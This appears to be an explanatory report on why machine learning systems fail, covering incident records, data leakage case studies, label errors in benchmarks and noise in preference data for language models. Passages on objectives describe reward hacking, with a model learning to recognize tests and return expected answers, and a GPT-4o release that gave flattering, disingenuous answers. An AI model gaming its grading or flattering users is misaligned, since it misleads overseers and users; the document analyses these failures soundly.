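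| RAND | Experienced data scientists and engineers | 65 interviews about projects | A separate group, no share available | A misunderstood problem was the most common cause, no share available |

An average of these shares would be meaningless because outages, news stories and abandoned projects are different things, and one fault can produce all of them or none. For example, a change in the number of outages at Google would change the average even if nothing had changed at hospitals.

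The researchers also had different rules for incidents with several causes. Ranganathan and colleagues chose the cause that came first in the incident's written summary, while Chen and colleagues chose the most prominent one. Gao and colleagues kept every label that applied, so their eight categories add up to about 155%. Under these rules, a server crash caused by a malformed data file could count as a data fault, an engine fault or both.

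*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says that comparing causes across many incidents requires a common classification and reporting system, and that this kind of analysis is still at an early stage. The European Union's AI Act now requires providers of AI systems classified as posing systemic risk to report serious incidents, which may eventually produce better records.

### Failures that nobody records

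A more serious problem is that some failures are much easier to notice than others. A server that stops responding sets off an alarm, but a model trained on bad data can give slightly worse answers while appearing to work normally.

In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), an engineer describes a data pipeline with a faulty filter. The team took a few months to notice that the filter had excluded a quarter of their data. A feature review might not have helped, because a model trained on the remaining three quarters could easily rely on sensible features and still perform badly for the people whose data was missing.

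Many organizations wouldn't notice such a problem. Murphy and Underwood's *Unsolved Problems in MLOps* cites a 2024 survey in which half of the practitioners who responded did not monitor the performance of their deployed models. Even when companies do, automatic monitors detect bad answers less reliably than crashes. Automatic alarms caught about 74% of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, which were mostly timeouts and similar breakdowns. In the broader set of Microsoft generative AI incidents, people rather than monitors reported 38.3%, compared with 13.7% for the company's other cloud services, and it was often users who found the invalid answers.

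A small calculation shows how much this can distort a count. Let d be the true share of failures that come from data, a the fraction of data failures that someone notices, and b the fraction of all other failures that someone notices. The share of data failures in the records is then:

recorded share = a·d / (a·d + b·(1 − d))

Suppose, using invented numbers, that data causes half of all failures, and that people notice 20% of those but 90% of the others. Data's share of recorded failures would then be 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or about 18%. A low figure such as 11.1% is therefore compatible with data being the leading cause. Failures caused by wrong objectives can be undercounted in the same way, perhaps even more severely, because a model optimized for the wrong target may do well on every measure its builders chose.

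People who do notice a decline may also misdiagnose it. *Data distribution shifts and monitoring* attributes a large percentage of apparent differences between a model's inputs and its training data to internal errors, such as pipeline bugs, missing values filled in wrongly, or the wrong version of a model. People naturally assume instead that the world has changed. For example, a shopkeeper who sees recorded demand for umbrellas collapse might blame a dry spring when a script had dropped the data from rainy regions.

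Serving faults make up most of the severe incidents that Microsoft has published for its language-model services, and reviewing features can't prevent them. Faults in training data certainly reach deployed systems, and public records probably understate how often. It is unknown whether they are more common than wrong objectives. So a company can't justify feature review by saying that most AI failures come from bad data, but the small number of data faults in incident databases isn't a good reason to reject it either. The company would have to look at its own systems, where it can trace causes that outsiders can't see.

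### The case that objectives matter more

Some researchers think that counting past failures misses the main danger. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, holds that the serious danger from advanced models is training that rewards them for scoring well rather than for actually helping. Such a model may learn to game the grading instead of doing the job. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether data faults are more common, because most of them make a model worse at its job, while a wrong objective can lead a very capable model to pursue the wrong goal effectively.

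A mild version of the problem has already reached the public. Murphy and Underwood describe a 2025 release of GPT-4o that OpenAI intended to have a more intuitive and effective personality. Instead, the model tended to give answers that were, in OpenAI's words, "overly supportive, but disingenuous". Several factors contributed, including user feedback that had validated the model's behavior in the short term.

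The repair test suggests that this was mainly objective misspecification. Every user who approved of a flattering answer may really have liked it, in which case the records contained no errors to correct. OpenAI wanted answers that served people well, and short-term approval is an imperfect measure of that. The same weakness affects how companies check new models. Murphy and Underwood report that Microsoft's Azure division tests new models partly by seeing whether enough employees click a thumbs-up button. That should catch outrageous answers but is less likely to catch pleasant ones that are subtly wrong.

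Incident counts can't refute Christiano's argument, because it concerns models more capable than those behind most recorded incidents, and because a model that games its grading will look like a success. They can't confirm it either, because it is a claim about severity. A reader who accepts it could still want to catch the ordinary data faults that harm patients or customers today.

The two kinds of fault are also harder to separate in this setting than the argument implies. Suppose a company trains a model to write programs and rewards it whenever a program passes a set of tests. The model learns to recognize the tests and return the expected answers without doing the calculation. If the company wrote thorough tests but a bug skipped most of them, the fault is in the pipeline, and fixing the bug would remove the problem. If nobody knows how to write tests that capture what a good program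 is, the objective itself is at fault. The model's behavior would look the same in both cases. A bug can even reverse an objective, as at OpenAI in 2019, when one made training reward the answers it was supposed to punish.

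## Which kinds of leakage would an expert see in a list of features?

Leakage is the one data fault that researchers have counted across many fields. Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields, which together found leakage in 294 published papers. Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, covered 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers by May 2024, its most recent update as of July 2026.

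The survey covers published studies and deliberately excludes products in use. Its totals don't give an error rate, because it lists only reviews that found errors. One review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers, and one in medicine found them in 3 of 15. Several other entries each concern a single paper that someone had already criticized. Kapoor and Narayanan call their total a lower bound, partly because most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

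### Eight types of leakage

Whether a domain expert could have helped depends on the type of leak. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types. The last column below shows how many of the 41 reviews on the running list report each type. Many reviews report more than one.

| Type | Example | Would a feature look odd? | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test set | Builders score the model on the records it learned from | No | 14 |
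| Preprocessing before the split | Builders fill gaps in training and test records together | No | 10 |
| Feature selection before the split | Builders pick the most predictive genes using all patients, including the test patients | Perhaps | 9 |
| Duplicates | The same X-ray is in both sets | No | 4 |
| Illegitimate features | A blood-pressure drug predicts hypertension | Often | 7 |
| Temporal leakage | Builders train on 2020 data and test on 2015 data | No | 4 |
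| Related records | Two tissue images from one patient, one in each set | Rarely | 11 |
| Sampling bias in the test set | The test leaves out borderline cases of autism | Rarely | 6 |

In several of these types, the model may be fine and only its score is wrong. Suppose a team trains a model to recognize skin cancer, and 200 of its test photographs are also in the training set. The model can do well on those 200 from memory, so its score is too high. But it may still rely mainly on the color and outline of a mole, as a dermatologist would want. A missing test set or one from the wrong period is just as hard to see, because a list of the features a model relies on doesn't show which records it was tested on. Preprocessing can change a feature's values without changing its name.

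Leakage from feature selection is harder for an expert to see. If a team uses all its patients, including the test patients, to pick the 50 most predictive genes out of 20,000, some will be there by chance, and a geneticist may find a few of them strange. But a team that selected genes properly, from the training patients alone, would pick some by chance too. The difference is that those genes would then score poorly on the test patients. A strange gene is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't point to this leak in particular.

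Experts can occasionally see signs of related records and sampling bias. A heat map might highlight a stain that appears on every slide from one patient, or a hospital's tag on an X-ray when all the test images come from that hospital. But leaving out borderline cases of autism makes the test easier without adding anything odd to the model.

Illegitimate features are the type of leakage an expert has a good chance of seeing. Seven of the 41 reviews report them, and only two of those report no other problem. We can't tell from this what share of the 648 papers had one, because the list counts types by review, not by paper.

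### Civil wars and missing data

Kapoor and Narayanan's case study contains a leak that no list of features would have revealed. Some political scientists had reported that complex machine learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan checked the code of 12 papers whose complete code and data were available. Four had leakage, the same four that claimed an advantage for complex models.

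Kapoor and Narayanan explain the faults in detail in an earlier version of the article, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022). In 2016 Muchlinski and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.94 for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. In the test data for that model, more than 95% of the values were missing, and 70 of the 90 features had no value for any test case.

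The team used a program to estimate missing values from the other columns. They ran it on the training and test data together, and the columns it used included the answer, war or peace. If a test country was at peace and its agricultural exports were missing, the program filled in a figure typical of peaceful countries in the training data, so the random forest could infer the answer from that figure. When Kapoor and Narayanan filled in the missing values without using the test data, the random forest's AUC fell to 0.64, slightly below the 0.68 of the best logistic regression.

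The forest's most important feature was agricultural exports as a share of the economy. An expert on civil war would have had no reason to reject it, since a country's economy may well affect its risk of war. A curve of risk against this feature might have revealed more than a ranking. The invented values for peaceful countries fell in a narrow range, so the curve would probably have dipped sharply there, though the expert would still have had to guess why.

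Two published critiques by other specialists objected to the paper's methods, but neither mentioned the leak. Muchlinski and colleagues revised their code in response, and the leak was in both versions. One of the critics, Wang, repeated the error by reusing the filled-in data, as Colaresi and Mahmood had done in 2017.

Kapoor and Narayanan also ran a simulation with a single feature, GDP, that was loosely related to war. They deleted some of the GDP values at random and filled them in using the training and test data together. The model appeared more accurate as they deleted more values.

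The fourth paper, by Kaufman, Kraft and Sen, had a leak that an expert could see. Its features included the number of civil wars in progress, the estimated length of the war and the aims of the rebels. The dataset records rebel aims only where a war has begun, so a political scientist who read the definitions would have objected immediately. The reported accuracy was 99.0%. After correction, no model did better than 97.5%, the same accuracy as predicting that every country will be in the same state as last year. Yet the paper appeared in a leading political science journal. The dataset's own names for these features, such as "sdwars" and "durest", probably made the leak harder to notice.

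### Features that contain the answer

The hypertension example that Kapoor and Narayanan cite is the clearest case of a feature list revealing leakage. *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2018) used health records covering almost 95% of Maine's population to predict who would receive a first diagnosis of hypertension in the following year. The model reached an AUC of 0.870 on 680,810 people, compared with 0.71 to 0.81 for earlier models. It was already in use in Maine when the paper came out.

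Three years later, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, pointed out that five of the six most important features in Ye and colleagues' model were common blood-pressure drugs. Ye and colleagues had excluded anyone with a recorded diagnosis of hypertension, but the model could still pick out people whose doctors were treating them for hypertension without having recorded the diagnosis. Their paper's discussion of important features was mainly about those such as age, chronic disease and mental illness, and the full ranking was in an appendix.

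Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues didn't establish how much of the 0.870 came from the drugs, and they asked for a new figure without them. To show how large such an effect can be, they predicted which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care, with and without a feature for mechanical ventilation, which usually begins only after admission. Removing that feature lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.64, and the share of flagged patients who entered intensive care from 49% to 17%. *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* (2026) used blood-pressure prescriptions to define the outcome instead of to predict it, and reached an AUC of about 0.77. That is in line with the older models, but the study covered ten years and only men, so it isn't a direct check on the Maine result.

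A feature can contain the answer and still look sensible. In 2026, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviewed models of kidney disease and found that many used the laboratory values that doctors use to define the disease. A kidney specialist would expect to see those values at the top of the list and would be more worried if they were missing. Using them to classify patients by their current condition is fine, but they become a leak when the result is presented as early prediction.

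### Predicting sepsis after treatment has begun

The same problem affected the Epic Sepsis Model, which was in use at hundreds of US hospitals. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, built it to warn clinicians early of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the company's director of nursing listed medication orders among the model's inputs. A doctor would expect patients on antibiotics to have more sepsis. But a doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a warning that depends on the order comes too late to be much use.

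The label had a similar flaw. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the developers had set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays, using a more standard definition and excluding alerts issued after a clinician had acted. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the model caught only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

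In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues then measured the effect of timing in 77,582 hospital stays. They counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians had begun to act.

| Predictions included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
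| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 |

The last figure is no better than guessing. It also applies to most sepsis cases, because in 84.8% of them a sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, since less is known about a patient early in a stay. But University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) concludes that the model was responding to whether patients had received tests or treatment.

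Epic released a second version in November 2022. It uses a new definition of sepsis, but its inputs still include medication and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. A 2026 study of 227,091 hospital stays, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, along with many false alarms. Those AUCs don't show that the leak is gone, because the first version also scored 0.87 when late predictions were counted.

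An expert can't judge features like these without knowing when the hospital recorded them. In *Medical Data Mining*, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) say that if a model predicts at time t an outcome that is settled later, every input must have the value it had at time t. They report breaking this rule at IBM, when they were predicting which companies would buy its products. They had sales records up to a fixed date, but could only get the companies' websites as they looked later. The name of an IBM product on a website predicted its purchase, presumably because companies mentioned the product after buying it. The team deleted the obvious words and accepted that subtler ones might remain.

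### Patient numbers and scanners

Removing an odd feature doesn't necessarily remove the leak. In the 2008 KDD Cup, a data-analysis contest, entrants had to identify breast cancer from X-ray data on 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had the disease. Perlich, Melville and colleagues won partly because they noticed that a patient's identification number predicted cancer (*Breast Cancer Identification*, 2008).

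| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| Above 4,000,000 | 1,044 | 1.7% |

The organizers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to include more cancer cases. One task was to list as many definitely healthy patients as possible. Models without the number typically made their first mistake within about 200 patients, while models with it listed around 1,100 before making one.

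Any radiologist would reject a patient number as a sign of cancer. But few model builders would think of using it as an input, so the radiologist would probably never see it on a list of features. Perlich and colleagues found the leak by plotting the raw data, which took no medical knowledge. Their simple plot at least showed where to look, although Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues maintain that no statistical method can point out leakage.

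Perlich and colleagues suspected that deleting the patient number would not remove the leak. Using only the suspicious spots that were not cancer, they tried to predict a patient's number range from the 117 image features the organizers had supplied. They identified the lowest range with an AUC of 0.865 and the highest with an AUC of 0.75. The images evidently differed by source, so any model could partly infer the source, and from it the likely rate of cancer. A radiologist could not have objected to these features, because the organizers never said what they were.

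Rosset and colleagues found another leak in a contest to identify patients who had caught pneumonia in hospital. The organizers had deleted the pneumonia codes from the records, which left patients who had had only pneumonia with no conditions listed. The number of conditions is a reasonable feature, and a doctor might expect patients with more of them to be at higher risk, but in this data patients with none were at high risk. An expert could have seen this in a plot of risk against the number of conditions, but not in a ranking of features by importance.

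In a study of hip fractures, the leak was in the X-ray images rather than in any named feature. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a neural network that detected fractures in X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. They then tested it again, choosing patients without fractures who resembled those with fractures. Matching for age and sex lowered the AUC only to 0.76. Matching for weight, pain and recent falls as well lowered it to 0.67. Matching also for hospital details, such as the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, lowered it to 0.52, about the same as guessing.

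Another network could identify the model of scanner that had taken an X-ray almost perfectly (AUC 1.00). Hospital details alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, better than the image did. Badgeley and colleagues describe this as confounding, but it works like a leak, because the link between scanner and fracture may not hold at the next hospital. A heat map might not have helped, since a scanner's marks can be spread over the whole image. The problem isn't inevitable, as another team's hip-fracture model kept an AUC of 0.99 after a similar test, although there were fewer details to match.

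### How people noticed the leaks

Including the cancer microbiome study, that makes ten cases.

| Case | How someone first noticed | Could a feature list have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer microbiome | Odd features | Partly |
| Hypertension in Maine | Odd features | Yes |
| IBM sales | Odd features | Yes |
| Breast cancer contest | Exploring the raw data | Only if the patient number was an input |
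| Pneumonia contest | Exploring the raw data | Only with a risk curve |
| Civil war, filled-in data | Reading the code | No |
| Civil war, stand-ins for the outcome | Reading the code | Yes |
| Epic sepsis model | Failed replication | Yes, but the features looked sensible |
| Hip fractures | A planned test | No |
| Kidney disease models | A review of the studies' methods | Yes, but the features looked sensible |

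Three of the ten leaks were found because a feature looked odd. None were found because a score looked implausibly high, although some scores should have raised doubts. In the pneumonia contest, for example, treating the number of conditions as a set of categories instead of a quantity raised the AUC from 0.80 to 0.88. Rosset and colleagues write that such a large gain from such a small change should have caused concern.

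People with technical training caught the problem in all three cases. The microbiome critics, the epidemiologists in the hypertension case and the data scientists at IBM all knew how to build models.

The three-in-ten figure is not a detection rate, because the table contains only leaks that somebody found, and an outsider can spot a blood-pressure drug in a published ranking much more easily than a mistake in unpublished code. Kapoor and Narayanan could not check three other eligible civil-war papers for the same fault because their complete code and data were not shared. Published cases therefore probably make odd features look more useful for finding leaks than they are. Some bias also runs the other way, because a team that drops an absurd feature before publication has no reason to write about it. Rosset and colleagues, who had won both contests by looking for leaks, were "by no means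 certain" that they had found all of them.

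## Do label errors show up in the features a model relies on?

Leakage often involves a feature that shouldn't be there. With a label error, every feature can be correct, so an expert who reviews features has less evidence of a problem. Whether the expert can detect label errors depends mostly on where they occur. Random errors leave the model's reliance on each feature looking normal. If the errors are concentrated in one hospital, the model may learn to use the hospital as a predictor, which an expert could find odd.

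### How confident learning finds wrong labels

Builders usually look for label errors in the records rather than in the features. The surest way is to have people check every label, but this is slow, so a model can first pick out the suspicious ones. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a method for this with the following steps:

1. Split the records into four parts. Train a model on three of them, use it to predict the labels of the fourth, and repeat until every record has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
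2. Calculate a threshold for each class. The threshold for "dog" is the average probability of "dog" that the model gives to records labeled "dog".
3. For each record, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and pick the most probable of these. If it differs from the recorded label, count the record as probably mislabeled.
4. Have people check the records that step 3 picks out.

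Suppose a photograph of a dog is labeled "fox". The thresholds are 0.6 for fox and 0.8 for dog, and the model gives it a probability of 0.1 for fox and 0.9 for dog. Only "dog" reaches its threshold, so the method flags the photograph. Each class needs its own threshold because a model can be much more confident about some classes than others.

The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. For example, a leopard is more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but every leopard is equally likely to be labeled "jaguar". This assumption fails if one hospital makes more labeling mistakes than another.

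In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used the method on ten popular test sets. They showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. At least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick drawings.

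These were minimum figures, because nobody checked the examples that the method had not flagged. For ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the estimate was 5.8%. Annotators have since relabeled the same 50,000 images from scratch, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to the new ones. The figure from an older relabeling is 15.7%. The two relabelings disagree on whether the original label is right for 14% of images, so some of these errors are matters of judgement.

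### Audits of recent benchmarks

More recent audits have focused on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare language models. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) rechecked 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gathered 2,500 very difficult questions from subject specialists for Humanity's Last Exam, and Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to verify all of them in *HLE-Verified*.

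SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from real software projects. In place of a label, each task has automated tests that determine whether a model's code is correct. OpenAI audited the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), and later audited a harder alternative, SWE-Bench Pro, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

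| Benchmark | Who checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14 experts, who read 5,700 questions | An estimated 6.49% of all questions have errors |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Outside and in-house experts, with help from models | 668 questions correct as published, 1,143 corrected, 689 undecided |
| SWE-bench Verified | At least six engineers per task, for 138 tasks that a model often failed | 59.4% of the 138 tasks flawed |
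| SWE-Bench Pro | Automated screening of 731 tasks, then AI agents and five engineers per flagged task | About 30% of tasks broken |

These figures are not comparable. The MMLU figure includes unclear questions as well as wrong answers, and the errors are spread very unevenly across subjects. In virology, 57% of the questions that the experts read had some kind of error. The SWE-bench Verified figure covers only tasks that a model kept failing, where flawed tasks are bound to be common. The flawed tasks number 82, or at least 16% of the full 500. Guo found the same effect on ImageNet, where 61% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong had a wrong label.

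Wrong labels in a benchmark can also hide a model's real mistakes, because developers get used to blaming the benchmark. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) corrected examples from fifteen popular benchmarks and found that leading models still failed some elementary-school math problems.

All of these are errors in tests, not in training data, so a review of a model's features could not reveal them.

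### An audit of training labels

In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) checked training labels. RVL-CDIP is a set of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letters, memos and invoices. Its training set has 320,000 of them. Seven undergraduate volunteers spent about two years looking at every page, and the project lead reviewed each label they rejected or doubted.

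About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, both overall and in the training pages, counting pages that fit two categories equally well. The "letter" category had the highest error rate, at 31%. When the team could assign a better label to a page wrongly labeled "letter", it was "memo" 84% of the time.

Larson and Leach tried confident learning on the 40,000 test pages with eleven different models, and it found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the labels that the reviewers had rejected or were unsure about. The most accurate model found the fewest. A model trained on thousands of memos labeled "letter" learns to classify such pages as letters, so its prediction for another mislabeled memo matches the wrong label and confident learning doesn't flag it.

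Northcutt and colleagues saw signs of this in 2021, when larger models matched the wrong labels on mislabeled test images more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. Confident learning, which flags likely label errors, can also disagree with people for other reasons. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the errors the method flagged did not match the ones people recognized.

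None of these audits covers medical records. A similar audit of those would be much harder, because doctors would have to reread thousands of patient files, and for many diagnoses the file contains little more than an earlier doctor's conclusion.

### Why random errors look normal

Suppose that patients with a certain set of features have a true probability p of being ill, and that clerks flip each label at random with probability r. A patient's record says "ill" if the patient is ill and the label is intact, or if the patient is healthy and the label is flipped. The probability that a model will learn from these records is therefore:

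recorded probability = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = r + (1 − 2r)p

If r is 0.1, a true risk of 0.8 becomes 0.74 and a true risk of 0.2 becomes 0.26. High-risk patients still rank above low-risk patients, as they do for any r below one half. A risk curve keeps its rises and dips in the same places, but with r at 0.1 every difference along it shrinks by a fifth. A nurse looking at the curve for age will see risk rising with age, as it should. To notice that the curve is too flat, the nurse would have to know quite precisely how steep it should be.

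Rare diseases are a partial exception. With the same error rate, a true risk of 1% becomes a predicted risk of 10.8%, and an expert may well notice that this is too high. But the expert would detect the problem from the overall rate, not from any feature.

The formula also describes results for a very large number of records. In a small dataset, a few flipped labels can make an irrelevant feature look important by chance. If only four patients take a certain drug and clerks wrongly record two of them as ill, the drug may seem dangerous. An expert might correctly reject the drug as a feature, but such flukes also occur when every label is correct.

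In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a model to tell birds from dogs after randomly flipping 10% of the training labels. For the training images with flipped labels, they compared this model's heat maps with those from a model trained on the correct labels. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every attribution method they tried. The flipped labels did lower accuracy on new images, from 94% to 88%.

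They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling models that identify dog breeds. The testers saw photographs, the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With one common type of heat map, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 1 for a model trained on wrong labels. The testers rejected the bad model, overwhelmingly because its predictions were wrong, which anyone who knows dog breeds can see. A doctor usually can't judge a prediction about the future this way, because nobody yet knows whether it is right.

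The heat maps did reveal a visible fault in the images. When Adebayo and colleagues put all the birds against a sky and all the dogs in a bamboo forest, the maps highlighted the backgrounds. This supports the idea, at least for heat maps, that feature displays reveal spurious signals but not random label errors. The experiment did not include risk curves or rankings, so only the algebra supports the claim for those.

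### When errors follow a pattern

Suppose instead that one hospital records 30% of its ill patients as healthy, perhaps because test results arrive after the file is closed. If half of its patients are ill, only 35% will be recorded as ill. At a hospital with similar patients and accurate records, the figure will be 50%, so the hospital's name predicts the label. In a model built as a sum of curves, like the pneumonia model, being treated at the first hospital would contribute about −0.62 to a patient's score. An expert could reasonably ask why the same patient would be at lower risk there.

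The expert can't question the hospital's name as a feature if the builders left it out of the model. The model may then rely on a stand-in such as the type of scanner, as in the hip-fracture study. Even if the name is listed, the expert may accept it, assuming that the hospital treats milder cases or provides better care. That kind of explanation was correct in the asthma case.

A consistent error can also be as hard to see as a random one. If every hospital misses 30% of its ill patients, every recorded probability is 0.7 times the true one. All the risks keep their order, and no hospital stands out. An error appears in a list of features only if its rate varies with the model's inputs. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) reports a related finding about accuracy, that errors do the most damage when their rate depends on the features. Experiments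 that only flip labels at random therefore make models look more robust than they are.

RVL-CDIP contains an error that an expert could catch. Some of its pages are placeholders that say "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE". Of the 494 pages containing the words "image not available", 375 are labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all 45 classified all 54 such pages in the test set as advertisements, including 11 with other labels. Anyone who saw that a model used the words "not available" as a sign of advertising would object.

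The confusion between letters and memos affects far more pages but would be harder to spot. Larson and Leach relabeled 3,253 pages from "letter" to "memo". A model trained on the old labels may treat a line beginning "FROM" as weak evidence of a letter, and an archivist might find that sensible, since letters have senders too.

Feature displays did reveal another problem with the same data. According to Larson and Leach, an earlier team noticed that models often relied on the identification codes that lawyers had stamped on the pages. The codes alone are enough to classify 69% of pages correctly. They are a spurious signal rather than a label error, because a page can have a misleading code and a correct label.

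### When experts made the errors

In the cases so far, the expert has known better than whoever recorded the labels, but labels often come from the reviewer's own profession. For Humanity's Last Exam, specialists wrote the questions and other specialists reviewed them. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for scientific research, later found that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers. The exam's organizers did their own check and estimated the error rate at 18%.

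SWE-bench Verified had a more careful review, in which three engineers independently checked each task to remove unfair ones. Yet many of the tasks they approved had tests that rejected correct code. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description. OpenAI gave up on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation after finding that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

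Other engineers eventually found these faults, so not all engineers miss them. But those engineers had a list of tasks that models kept failing, and they examined the tasks directly. Looking at a model's features provides neither advantage.

An error is much harder to catch if the whole profession makes it. Suppose that 30% of both men and women with a certain kind of chest pain are having a heart attack, but doctors miss a third of the cases in women. The recorded risk will be 30% for men and 20% for women, and a model will learn that being a woman lowers the risk. Because this error follows a feature, it is visible on the list, but a cardiologist who shares the belief that caused the missed diagnoses will find the pattern plausible and approve it. Epic's original sepsis labels had a milder form of this problem, because they dated the illness from the moment a clinician acted. The preference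 data used to train language models can have the same problem, because each label is a person's judgement.

Showing the chest-pain model to more cardiologists would not help much if they were all trained the same way. Testing every patient's blood for signs of heart damage would help more, because the result doesn't depend on what the doctor suspects.

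## How much of the human feedback behind language models is wrong?

A blood test can show that a doctor mislabeled a heart patient, but there is often no comparable test for the labels used to train language models. These labels, called *preference data*, record which of two answers to the same question a person judged better.

Developers usually use preference data in two stages. They first train a *reward model* to give every answer a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will choose:

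P(people choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point higher than B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The program usually also penalizes writing that drifts too far from the language model's original style, because training for high scores alone can produce gibberish. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the chosen and rejected answers, but bad labels affect the result either way.

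### A reward with the wrong sign

The best-known fault in this kind of training came from a bug in the code, not from the labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes how a team at OpenAI trained a language model to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. The team had told its labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. A change to the code then reversed the sign of the reward, so training rewarded text that the labelers disliked. That would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting from the original model, and the model kept writing natural English. It quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

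A review of features would probably have missed this pipeline bug. The reward model had presumably learned, correctly, that people reject explicit text, so its features would have looked fine. Anyone who read a page of the output would have noticed the problem at once. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that labelers should be able to stop a training run, as Toyota workers can stop the assembly line by pulling a cord.

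The same project also trained models to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, where it had a less dramatic problem that a list of features might have revealed. Labelers preferred one model's summaries to the human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. But that model mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues think some labelers may have checked mainly for copying, because that is quick and a copied sentence is usually true.

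An editor who saw "copies sentences from the article" near the top of a feature list would have asked about it. But removing that feature would have made the summaries less accurate. The researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries from the copying model to be accurate, compared with 19 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries.

### Where the noise figures come from

Researchers often call wrong or unreliable preference labels "noise". Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *How Humans Help LLMs* that noise exceeds 20% in many datasets, but they cite four papers from 2023 for this figure and did not measure it themselves.

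Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the error rates themselves with Cleanlab, a program that flags likely label errors by confident learning. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used a simpler method. They trained a reward model on all the labels and counted the pairs in which it gave the rejected answer the higher score.

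| Dataset | Who chose the answers | Share flagged | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.44% | Cleanlab |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% | Cleanlab |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.09% | Cleanlab |
| TL;DR (Reddit summaries) | People | 20% | Reward model |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" data) | People | 25% | Reward model |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% | Cleanlab |
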